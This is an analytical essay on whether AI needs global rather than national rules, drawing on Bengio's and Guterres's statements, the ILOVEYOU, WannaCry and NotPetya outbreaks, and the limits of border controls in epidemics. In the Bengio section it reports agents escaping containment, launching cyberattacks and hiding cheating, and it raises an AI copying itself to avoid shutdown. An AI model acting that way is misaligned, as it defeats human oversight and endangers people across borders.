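# Computer viruses, pandemics and the case for global rather than national AI controls

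## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

National governments make most of the binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), but people almost everywhere use the same few models. A main dispute in AI governance, the study of how laws, standards and institutions should steer the technology, is whether national rules can be enough. One argument for global rules is that a computer virus or an epidemic that begins in one country can harm people in many others. Supporters conclude that if AI can help start either one, no country can protect its citizens just by regulating AI at home, so the rules have to be worldwide.

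"Computer virus" here means any malicious software that copies itself, including worms, which spread without a user's help. A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other biological agent that causes disease. National control means a rule on AI that one state makes and enforces, even if it affects firms or users abroad. A small-group agreement is an agreement among the few states that matter most for a problem, such as the United States and China. Global control means a rule meant to bind all or nearly all states. People who call for "international cooperation" on AI often don't say whether a small-group agreement would satisfy them.

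### Bengio's statements

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has been making the argument to lawmakers and diplomats since 2023. In July of that year he told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), that biological and computer viruses, like the internet and social media, have "no strong national borders". He concluded in the same sentence that it would "of course" be critically important to negotiate international agreements that keep policies against catastrophic AI risks "well synchronized worldwide". The remark comes near the end of a long document, and he did not spell out how the conclusion follows from the lack of borders.

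Elsewhere in the testimony, Bengio proposed minimum standards that states would set globally and domestic regulators would enforce, with commercial barriers to press countries into compliance. He also wanted a treaty and a UN agency to support it. His plan therefore keeps national regulators, but he argues that national control is not enough by itself.

Nine days later, Bengio (2023) used the same observation for a narrower purpose in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, which advised a US government advisory committee on the order in which to negotiate. He said the United States and China should first agree on principles for managing and monitoring AI risks. The G7 and other strategic countries could join next, and then the wider world, through bodies such as the UN. Countries without advanced AI, including those of the Global South, would also have to pass the proposed legislation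 and accept international monitoring. His reason was that the internet, computer viruses and biological viruses are "not much bound by national borders".

Bengio's reasoning depends on an unstated assumption that someone in a country that builds no advanced AI could still misuse AI. Such countries would also have to accept scrutiny over a technology that others develop. Bengio saw that they would want something in return and suggested a share of the benefits, such as help with the UN's development goals.

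By April 2026, Bengio could cite a specific model, Claude Mythos, which the US company Anthropic had kept from general release because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio saw no reason why attacks would stop at American infrastructure or citizens, "so this has to be an international affair". He wanted an agreement with China, whose leading models he put roughly six months behind the American ones.

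Two of his other points in that interview fit the argument less well. He asked governments, especially the US government, to place clearer obligations on AI companies so that their products do not inadvertently harm critical infrastructure in other countries. An American law of that kind would be a national control that also protected people abroad. He also objected that Anthropic had first shared Mythos only with American technology firms, which left other companies and countries without the same chance to find and fix their weaknesses. That objection concerns who gets access to defenses, and it would apply even if computer viruses could not cross borders.

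On September 23, 2026, Bengio raised the issue of borders again in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, but he did not mention viruses. He spoke about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers and networks as well as answering questions. His example in 2023 had been AutoGPT, software that let a chatbot act on the internet without a human in the loop. He told the Council that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide their cheating. He called this a threat that no member could contain alone and that "does not respect the borders we defend".

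### Governments and the United Nations

In November 2023, officials from 28 countries, including China and the United States, and from the European Union met in Britain and adopted similar reasoning in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, the two fields in Bengio's comparison. They wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation".

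"Best addressed" is a much weaker claim than "impossible to address in any other way". In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments also undertook to build risk-based policies at home and accepted that these might differ with national circumstances and legal systems. A government could therefore sign the text, agree with all its claims about risks that cross borders, and still prefer its own rules.

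The declaration was mainly concerned with frontier models, which its signatories defined by comparison with the most advanced AI models of the day. The category therefore changes as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and a rule that applied only to frontier models would no longer cover it.

In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) reduced the argument to a slogan for a conference in Shanghai in July: "Systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders." He meant common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility. That sentence alone does not show why national standards would fail, since cars and medicines also cross borders and countries still approve them under their own laws.

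Guterres had offered part of an explanation in Geneva eleven days earlier. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he argued that when countries do not align their methods, a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world and "protects no one". The point about costs is familiar from trade policy. The claim that differing national rules protect nobody is much stronger, and he gave no evidence for it in the speech.

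Guterres made a more careful version of the argument at a September press conference, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that every government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, including from AI threats, and that global coordination is also indispensable because AI and its risks cross borders. In November he asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted each country to have the chance to develop, test and use AI in its own way. Small states may want a say in global rules without wanting the monitoring that Bengio had in mind for them.

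Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised worries about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. That number measures attention and is little evidence of which rules the leaders would accept. Scientists have been more specific. Nichols' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that they asked for an international regulator in an open letter in October.

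Some heads of AI companies also want international cooperation. At the Security Council meeting where Bengio spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how risky they are. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed, among other things, narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

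Even that modest idea has critics. A few weeks before the meeting, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". The industry is split. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed. It also reports that executives whom President Trump brought together in September signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

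### Three versions of the argument

People who cite computer viruses and pandemics in the debate over AI rules make at least three different arguments, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the misuse version, AI helps people make real computer viruses and pathogens, which then spread in the usual ways. In the Senate testimony, Bengio said that an AI system that learns from molecular-biology data to design medicines could also design a weapon, and that AI could likewise design computer viruses able to defeat current defenses. Such attacks were possible before AI, but he feared that far more non-experts and malicious people would be able to attempt them. In a more extreme future case, the AI system would order DNA over the internet and hire people, who might not know what they were part of, to assemble a lethal pathogen. The virus can spread to other countries even if the AI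 model never leaves the one where it runs.

In the self-spreading version of the argument, the AI system copies itself from computer to computer. In 2023 testimony, Bengio wrote that AI programs and their internal states can be copied across computers "akin to computer viruses". He used the phrase to contrast durable software with mortal human brains, not to predict an outbreak, so it offers limited support for the argument. Later in the testimony he addressed the risk more directly, asking whether a superhuman AI with internet access could break into other computers and copy itself to many places so that nobody could easily shut it down. The serious incidents in his 2026 speech involved agents that escaped containment and attacked other systems, which an agent can do without leaving a working copy of itself anywhere.

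People can also do the copying. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. (Journalists often call such models "open-source".) Users can remove the developer's safeguards, and Nolan reported Bengio's warning that these models could ultimately pose a greater danger than Mythos. In Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success", because developing countries need models that they can adapt. Bengio and Guterres both advocate worldwide rules, but they differ on the kind of AI that crosses borders most easily.

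The precedent version of the argument is that the world already has international rules on disease and cybercrime, so it should have them for AI. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make this argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Robinson chaired, had earlier urged global cooperation on AI and cited a statement, signed by industry leaders, that ranked AI's risks with pandemics and nuclear war.

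That ranking concerns the size of the possible harm. Nuclear weapons do not copy themselves, so a person could accept the comparison and still deny that AI spreads like a computer virus or a disease. The misuse and self-spreading versions of the argument are meant to show that global rules are necessary, while the precedent version shows at most that states can agree on them. A precedent is also encouraging only if the earlier rules worked.

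### The premises, and the step that needs most support

The misuse version is closest to what Bengio told the Senate and the easiest to test. Here it is with the unstated steps filled in.

1. AI models help people to make dangerous computer viruses and pathogens that they could not otherwise have made, or not so easily.
2. Some people will use this help to cause harm unless rules stop them.
3. A computer virus or pathogen that someone releases in one country can spread to others.
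4. The other countries cannot keep it out, or hold the damage to a tolerable level, by their own efforts.
5. No single country's rules can stop people everywhere else from getting the help described in premise 1.
6. National control therefore cannot protect even the citizens of the country that adopts it.
7. A small-group agreement could not protect them either.
8. Protection therefore requires global control.

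Premises 1 and 2 are claims about AI and the people who use it. Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. The step from premise 3 ("harm crosses borders") to the conclusion ("rules must be global") needs the most support, but Bengio made it with the words "of course" and the Bletchley signatories with "and so". That step depends on premises 4, 5 and 7, each of which could be false even if premise 3 is true.

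The argument depends on premise 4. Contaminated food also crosses borders, but a country can inspect shipments at its ports and recall what gets through. If states could do something similar with computer viruses and pathogens, their spread across borders would not by itself call for a worldwide rule on AI.

Premise 5 depends heavily on which country makes the rule. Most states have little influence over a model that a foreign company develops, but a US rule on American developers changes what their users abroad can do. Bengio's April 2026 request for firmer obligations on American companies relies on this. Premise 7 faces a related difficulty. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's dialogue on AI governance, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two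 countries", the United States and China. If so, an agreement between those two might cover most of the danger at its source. The obvious reply concerns open-weight models. The developer's home state can set conditions before release, but it loses most of its control once people around the world hold copies, and the places where they run the model begin to matter.

The argument also depends heavily on what "protect" means in statement 6. If it means complete protection, the statement is probably true but not very interesting, since no national law on any subject provides that. If the statement means that national rules achieve almost nothing, as Guterres implied in Geneva, then a country that halved its own risk through domestic rules would be a counterexample. A global rule might still be worth having in that case, but its supporters would have to show how much it adds and what its drawbacks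 are. They would also have to show that states would obey it, because premise 3 would be as true as before if the least careful countries ignored the rule.

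## How do computer viruses cross borders, and where did national control fail?

Three well-known outbreaks, one in 2000 and two in 2017, only partly support the premise that countries cannot protect themselves from foreign computer viruses on their own.

A computer virus is a file, and copying a file takes almost no time or money. Once someone releases a virus, its victims' machines spread it, so its author needs no more money or staff to reach a million computers than to reach ten. Distance hardly matters either, because the internet delivers data to an address in Oslo about as easily from Manila as from across the street. A government can filter the traffic that enters its country, but a filter has to recognize a virus to block it, which is hard to do when the virus is new.

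Shared software also helps viruses cross borders. A virus is written to run on a particular system or exploit a particular flaw, and it usually does nothing to machines that lack them. All three outbreaks damaged computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Microsoft sold the same product in Kyiv, Copenhagen and Pittsburgh, so the same weakness existed in all three cities. A computer's risk often depended more on its software and network than on the country it was in.

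### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

On May 4, 2000, office workers in Asia began to receive emails with the subject line ILOVEYOU, usually from people they knew. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony from the US Congress's auditors, reports that once someone opened the attachment, the program mailed itself to every entry in the victim's Outlook address books, overwrote picture, video and music files, and tried to install a second program that stole passwords. Melissa, a virus from the year before, had mailed itself to only the first 50 addresses. ILOVEYOU spread west as offices opened, from Hong Kong to Europe and then the United States, according to Wikipedia's *ILOVEYOU*.

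Nobody knows how far the Love Bug spread. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* says about 84 million people received it and 2.5 to 3 million were affected, whereas News On 6, an Oklahoma television station, reported more than 10 million infections in the United States alone. Early damage estimates ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion. The GAO auditors declined to endorse any of them, because lost working time is hard to measure and firms rarely disclose all their losses. Press accounts tended to repeat figures near the top of the range.

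Investigators soon traced the virus to a telephone line in a Manila apartment. They suspected Onel de Guzman, a former computing student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords, as CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* recounts. But the National Bureau of Investigation was unsure which Philippine law anyone had broken, and this held up the search. Filipino investigators said the delays may have led to evidence being destroyed, News On 6 reported. Agents raided the apartment on May 8 and seized 17 diskettes but found no computer.

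The Philippines had no law against writing or releasing a virus. Investigators looked to a 1998 statute on credit cards and passwords, but the government's chief state counsel objected in a memorandum, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that a hacker's intention is "not to defraud but to destroy files". They still charged de Guzman in June with theft and with violating that statute. On August 21 the Department of Justice dropped all the charges, ruling that the credit-card law did not cover hacking and that the evidence of theft was inadequate. De Guzman had conceded only that he might have released the virus by accident.

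A bill that covered hacking had been before the Philippine Congress for four years. It passed in June, too late to apply to de Guzman. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, reported that the bill had languished partly because legislators did not understand it. She added that the virus had hurt richer countries most because they relied more on computers. The Philippines therefore had less to gain from closing the gap in its law than those countries, which had no vote on the bill.

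In May 2000, Pinsent Masons thought it "perhaps possible" to extradite a suspect to a country with suitable laws, such as the United States or Britain. The obstacle was dual criminality, the rule that a state hands over a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries. The treaty between the United States and the Philippines requires that the offense be punishable by more than a year in prison in both, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines* (1996). Unlike a fixed list of crimes, this clause covers new offenses as soon as both countries legislate, but at the time only the United States had done so.

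De Guzman's citizenship would not have protected him, because the treaty forbids either side to refuse extradition on that ground. The missing law prevented a trial in either country. *Transnational Extradition for Computer Crimes* (Soma, Muther and Brissette, 1997) had already examined how slowly extradition law responds to new kinds of crime, especially computer crime.

Of the three cases, ILOVEYOU best supports a global rule. If a treaty had required every state to outlaw malicious software, as the 2001 Budapest Convention requires of its members, prosecutors could have brought a proper case in Manila or sought extradition. It is more doubtful that the treaty would have prevented the outbreak. According to Wikipedia, de Guzman first designed the program to work only in Manila, removed the limit out of curiosity, and did not expect it to spread around the world. The threat of prison might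 have stopped him, but he does not seem to have chosen the Philippines for its lax laws.

During the outbreak, much depended on warnings and staff habits. A private information-sharing center for the financial industry alerted its members at 3 a.m. Washington time, while the FBI's center posted no notice until 11 a.m. and no advice on handling the virus until 10 p.m., according to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000). Nextgov's *Cybersentries assailed again* (2000) reports that signs of trouble had appeared in Asia and Western Europe hours before the first official American warning. GAO interviewed 20 federal agencies and found that 12 had first heard of the virus from their own users and one from colleagues in Europe.

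Seven of the 20 escaped widespread infection. The Commerce and Justice departments received many infected messages, but few staff opened the attachment because they had learned to be suspicious of unexpected email. Faster warnings from Asia would have helped the other 13, which is a reason for national warning centers to share information, and they can do that without a worldwide law.

### WannaCry, May 2017

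The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Windows network file sharing and built a tool, EternalBlue, to break in through it. The agency kept the flaw secret for five years, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Former employees said in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch to repair the flaw on March 14, 2017, reportedly after a tip-off. In April a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool.

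WannaCry, which appeared on May 12, was both ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, and a worm. It searched for other machines with the flaw and copied itself to them without anyone opening an email, infecting up to 10,000 computers an hour. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, counted more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. The White House later put the number at more than 300,000 in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). Steinberg and colleagues estimated the losses at about $4 billion.

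Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in Britain, halted much of the spread that same day, without at first realizing it. Writing as MalwareTech (2017), he explained in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* that the program tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain to track infections, as he had done with several thousand others in the past year. WannaCry was programmed to quit if the domain answered. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) pointed out that somebody was bound to register it sooner or later, since researchers do this all the time.

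Routine work by one person, Hutchins, protected computers in every country. British and American agencies helped him notify victims at home and abroad. It was a lucky escape, because the attackers could have removed the instruction and tried again. Hutchins urged everyone to patch before they did.

NHS Digital, the technology body of England's National Health Service (NHS), issued critical alerts about the patch in March and April. But WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of their devices, and others shut down their own systems as a precaution. The NHS canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere.

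The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organization was running Windows without the patch or in a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft still supplied updates. Properly managed firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet, would have protected even unpatched systems from the worm. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. This was a failure of national control, since a national body could not enforce its advice on English hospitals, but the British government could have fixed it without the agreement of any other country.

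Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after the outbreak, repeated the company's call for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. Such a treaty would have covered the NSA's decision to keep this flaw secret, but so would an American law, since a single American agency held the flaw and Washington could have ordered it to tell Microsoft. The better reason for a treaty is that governments are reluctant to give up weapons that their rivals keep.

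Earlier disclosure might not have helped much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* argues that no amount of warning would have got hospitals to abandon Windows XP or install patches in good time, and that the flaw would probably still have been exploitable years later. The two months the NHS wasted lend this some support. But XP machines were a minority of the NHS's infected devices, and five years is a long time in the life of an office computer, so with that much notice fewer of the other machines would probably have been open to attack.

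American prosecutors blamed this worm on a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean state, and in 2018 they charged one of its alleged members, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. If they were right, a global ban on releasing worms would have needed the cooperation of the government behind the attack to prevent it.

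### NotPetya, June 2017

The third outbreak began on June 27, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. Its makers, who were targeting Ukraine, broke into a small Ukrainian software firm and hid their program in updates to its tax software, M.E.Doc, which about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the Ukrainian government required vendors to use the software. This national tax rule helped give companies across the country the same weak point.

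NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers wanted to destroy data and had kept no means of unlocking the files. It spread using EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. With an administrator's password from one unpatched machine, the program could enter patched machines on the same network. This limits patching as a local defense, since one neglected computer could expose the careful users around it.

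The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk's technical staff had planned and budgeted for a more secure redesign of its global network, but that the company never carried it out because the work did not count toward its technology executives' pay. The malware spread from Ukraine through the undivided network and stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. It also wiped all but one of the about 150 servers that controlled access to the rest of the network. The exception was a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline, and employees carried its data to Britain by way of Nigeria. Maersk estimated that the attack cost it $250 million to $300 million.

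The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. The security news site Dark Reading reported that Maersk's security chief believed NotPetya had damaged about 600 companies. Two hospitals in Pennsylvania lost their most important computer systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). Nobody found an off switch this time. Maersk's staff took about two hours just to disconnect the company's network, and victims had to rebuild their systems.

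Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied it and noted that Russian computers had been infected too. The American indictment of 2020 names six officers of Russian military intelligence. Prosecutors had a law that covered the act, detailed evidence and a list of suspects, all of which they had lacked in the ILOVEYOU case. But the suspects lived in Russia and, if the charges are true, had acted for its government. Dual criminality does not help when a state would have to extradite its own officers for work they did on its behalf.

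A global rule on reporting software flaws might have kept EternalBlue from NotPetya's makers, but they would still have had Mimikatz, which was public. Much of the practical change after the attack came from companies. Maersk approved nearly every security measure its technical staff asked for. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of affected firms became more likely to take on alternative suppliers and to drop those firms.

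### Who was hurt, and how badly

About 80% of the systems that NotPetya struck were in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya (2017)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Losses varied widely among the multinational firms. According to figures collected by Crosignani and colleagues, Nuance, which provided dictation services to hospitals, lost $92 million, or about 1.6% of its assets. WPP, a British advertising group, lost $15 million, less than 0.04% of its assets. The damage to WPP was limited because it had never fully connected its systems. Ordinary local precautions made so much difference in these outbreaks that they do not fit Guterres's claim that a patchwork of national rules "protects no one."

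Domestic precautions could not prevent all the losses, though. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers of the firms that NotPetya struck lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the firms themselves. A customer could have patched every computer it owned and still found its containers stuck in a port. Merck, an American drug company, could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These losses are better evidence than the number of infected machines that countries cannot protect themselves alone. But they, too, were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, and governments and companies can address that dependence in advance.

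Attackers can also limit where their programs run. De Guzman's first version worked only in Manila, and some criminal groups have since written ransomware that quits when it finds a computer set to Russian. Such limits depend on the attacker's skill and wishes. NotPetya, for example, got into Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's biggest state-owned companies. When the limits do work, a country that attackers spare has less reason to arrest them or to join a treaty requiring it to do so.

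## How far can one country keep a disease out?

Closing a border usually just delays an epidemic, because cases abroad multiply so quickly. It looks like a better defense against disease than filtering internet traffic is against computer viruses, since a pathogen usually has to cross the border inside a person, an animal or a shipment, and a government can stop all three.

### The arithmetic of delay

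A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and the tenth round of infection has about a thousand. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. R depends on the pathogen, how many people are immune and how much people mix, so vaccines, isolation and lockdowns can all lower it. The speed of an epidemic also depends on the time between one infection and the next. If R is 2 and that interval is three days, new cases double every three days.

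If cases abroad double every D days, and border controls let through a fraction p of the infected travelers who would otherwise arrive, the number who get through on day t is proportional to p × 2^(t/D). The controls delay the same growth in arrivals by about D × log₂(1/p) days, because the epidemic abroad needs log₂(1/p) more doublings to make up for the travelers stopped at the border.

| Infected travelers stopped | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if cases double every 7 days |
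|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 7 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 23 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 70 days |

If infections double every three days, a country that stops 90% of infected travelers delays its outbreak by about 10 days. To delay it by another 10, the country has to stop 99% of them.

The formula assumes that growth abroad stays exponential and that the controls start before the disease arrives, cover every route and stay equally strict. It also assumes that R at home is above 1, so that arrivals can start an epidemic. It uses averages, but one infected traveler may infect nobody. If the number of people each case infects varies only by chance, a single case starts a lasting epidemic about 58% of the time when R is 1.5 and 89% when R is 2.5. If only a handful of infected people ever got in, a country might escape an epidemic altogether.

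*The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Caley, Becker and Philp, 2007) uses a fuller model that includes airport screening, infection during flights and outbreaks that die out. It measures the time from the discovery of an outbreak abroad until a second country has 20 cases at once. With R at 1.5 and 400 travelers a day, the median wait was 57 days without any controls. Cutting travel to 100 people a day added 9 days, and cutting it to 10 a day added 26. The simple formula predicts increases of about 9 and 24 days.

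Screening delayed the epidemic's arrival less, by only three days even if airport staff caught everyone with symptoms, because many infected travelers don't have symptoms yet. The best result came from combining a cut to 10 travelers a day with masks, prompt reporting of symptoms and quarantine for every flight with a detected case. This gave a 74% chance that the epidemic would never arrive, provided that it stayed in one source region. With R at 3.5, the same measures added nine days of delay, but the epidemic always arrived.

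### What happened in 2009 and 2020

A new strain of H1N1 influenza emerged in Mexico in 2009, and air traffic to and from the country fell by about 40%. Using a worldwide simulation, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues estimated in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread* (2011) that this drop delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than three days on average, and that a 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks. They also calculated how many new regions each infected region infects, a reproduction number for places. A few airports connect to so many others that this number stays above 1 even after deep cuts in travel.

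*The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of the Wuhan travel ban, used a version of the same model. The model divides the world into more than 3,200 areas around major transport hubs and moves simulated people between them using real data on flights and ground travel. The researchers started the simulated epidemic in late 2019 with 40 infections and adjusted R until the model matched the cases that other countries had found in travelers from China. They estimated an R of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days.

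China closed off Wuhan on January 23, 2020. In the model, this made no noticeable difference to the epidemic in the city and delayed it by only about three days in the rest of mainland China, where infected people had already arrived. The closure had a larger effect on other countries, which at first received 77% fewer cases from China. Within two to three weeks, the number of cases reaching them was rising again, as Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen replaced Wuhan as the main sources.

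Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated wider cuts in travel to and from mainland China. With a 40% cut, other countries would still have detected 170 imported cases a day by March 1, and with a 90% cut, they would have detected 35. But if early isolation and more careful behavior also reduced transmission by a quarter, the figure fell to 26 with only the 40% cut. Reducing transmission in China by a quarter therefore prevented slightly more imported cases than raising the travel cut from 40% to 90%.

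These models agree with the formula partly because they also assume exponential growth. Observational studies are a better test but are scarcer. Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023), in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, brought together five systematic reviews, three of which they had helped write. The reviews covered 135 studies. Only 43 were observational, and none of those examined border closure by itself. The reviews generally rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

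Grépin and colleagues concluded that the restrictions on Wuhan probably worked for a few weeks. Long quarantine was the most effective single measure. Symptom checks achieved little, and a test alone was unlikely to find more than about half of infected travelers. The researchers found little evidence that most other travel restrictions worked, including those against new variants. For example, when Britain restricted travel from southern Africa to keep out the Omicron variant, many strains had already arrived, and more soon came from the United States, whose travelers faced no controls.

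At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization advised against border restrictions when it declared an emergency under the International Health Regulations, the main global agreement on outbreaks. Grépin and colleagues think later evidence casts doubt on that advice, at least for some measures. Studies that compare countries still reach different conclusions. In a 2023 study of 166 countries, *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues found that total closures slowed transmission for a time. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* found no evidence that they did, but it did find a strong link between domestic lockdowns and slower spread.

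Timing may explain some of the disagreement. A study publicized by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine suggests that travel restrictions can work where each case infects about one other person (R between 0.95 and 1.05), but not where the virus is spreading fast. In most of the world, it was already spreading fast when governments acted.

### New Zealand and other islands

New Zealand held COVID-19 off for far longer than the formula suggests, mainly because it brought R at home below 1. An imported case then leads on average to only 1/(1−R) cases in total, including itself. *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control*, a modeling study of the country's first outbreak, puts R at 0.35 during the strictest lockdown, which means about 1.5 cases in total per imported case. Border controls kept the number of imported cases low, and lockdowns and contact tracing ended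 the outbreaks that still occurred.

New Zealand found its first COVID-19 case on February 28, 2020, and in March it closed its border to most noncitizens and ordered a national lockdown. Returning travelers later had to spend 14 days in quarantine facilities. The first outbreak caused 1,504 reported cases and 22 deaths before it ended in early June. The virus escaped from quarantine several times after that, but the government eliminated those outbreaks until the more contagious Delta variant became established in late 2021. The government then switched from elimination to suppression. The strictest level of border closure lasted 709 days.

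Most of the deaths New Zealand avoided by keeping Covid-19 out were prevented, not merely postponed. In *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025) counted deaths through the end of 2023, nearly two years after the virus began to spread widely there. Deaths were 2.0% above the expected number, compared with close to 10% in many similar countries. The disease has still caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths in New Zealand since 2020, as estimated in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) by the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned.

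The costs were also large. The government set up a response fund of about NZ$60 billion, including NZ$18 billion in wage subsidies, according to interest.co.nz's *Covid inquiry credits early response for saving lives*. The commission found that the financial support helped people obey the rules but also contributed to inflation. Around half of the fund's spending was not directly related to the pandemic, so the full amount overstates the cost of elimination.

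Auckland, the largest city, suffered much of the social harm. The region spent more than six months in lockdown in total, according to a minister in the next government (Scoop, *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*). RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports that the commission concluded the city's last lockdown went on longer than necessary, and that officials should have begun planning a way out of elimination much earlier in 2021. Even so, the inquiry's first phase had found that New Zealand spent less time in lockdown than many other countries.

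Other places had similar success. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021. Five had an explicit policy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Adjusted for age, they had on average 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the others had 167 more. Islands had 65 more deaths per 100,000 than expected, compared with 194 more elsewhere. Mongolia, which is landlocked between Russia and China, also had fewer deaths than expected after 406 days of the strictest closure.

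It is hard to say how much of this was due to border closures. Among islands that imposed the strictest closure, those that stayed closed longer had lower mortality. But when Boyd and colleagues controlled for government corruption in the 19 islands with data, the link was no longer statistically significant. Honest, capable governments may have kept their borders closed longer and also handled the rest of the pandemic better. The comparison also ends before China abandoned its policy in late 2022. The researchers found no consistent link between closures and economic growth, although rich countries with long closures grew more slowly than those with short ones.

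### Smallpox

A country that eliminates a disease has to keep guarding against it as long as it circulates elsewhere. Smallpox, whose severe form killed about three in ten people who caught it, kept returning to countries that had eliminated it. In 1972 a pilgrim brought it from Iraq to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case for about forty years. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it.

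In 1959 WHO's member states adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. Progress was slow until 1967, when WHO began a better-funded campaign under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. The world still had at least 10 million cases a year, and the disease was established in about 30 countries. The campaign used freeze-dried vaccine, which survived the heat, and a forked needle that needed less vaccine for each person.

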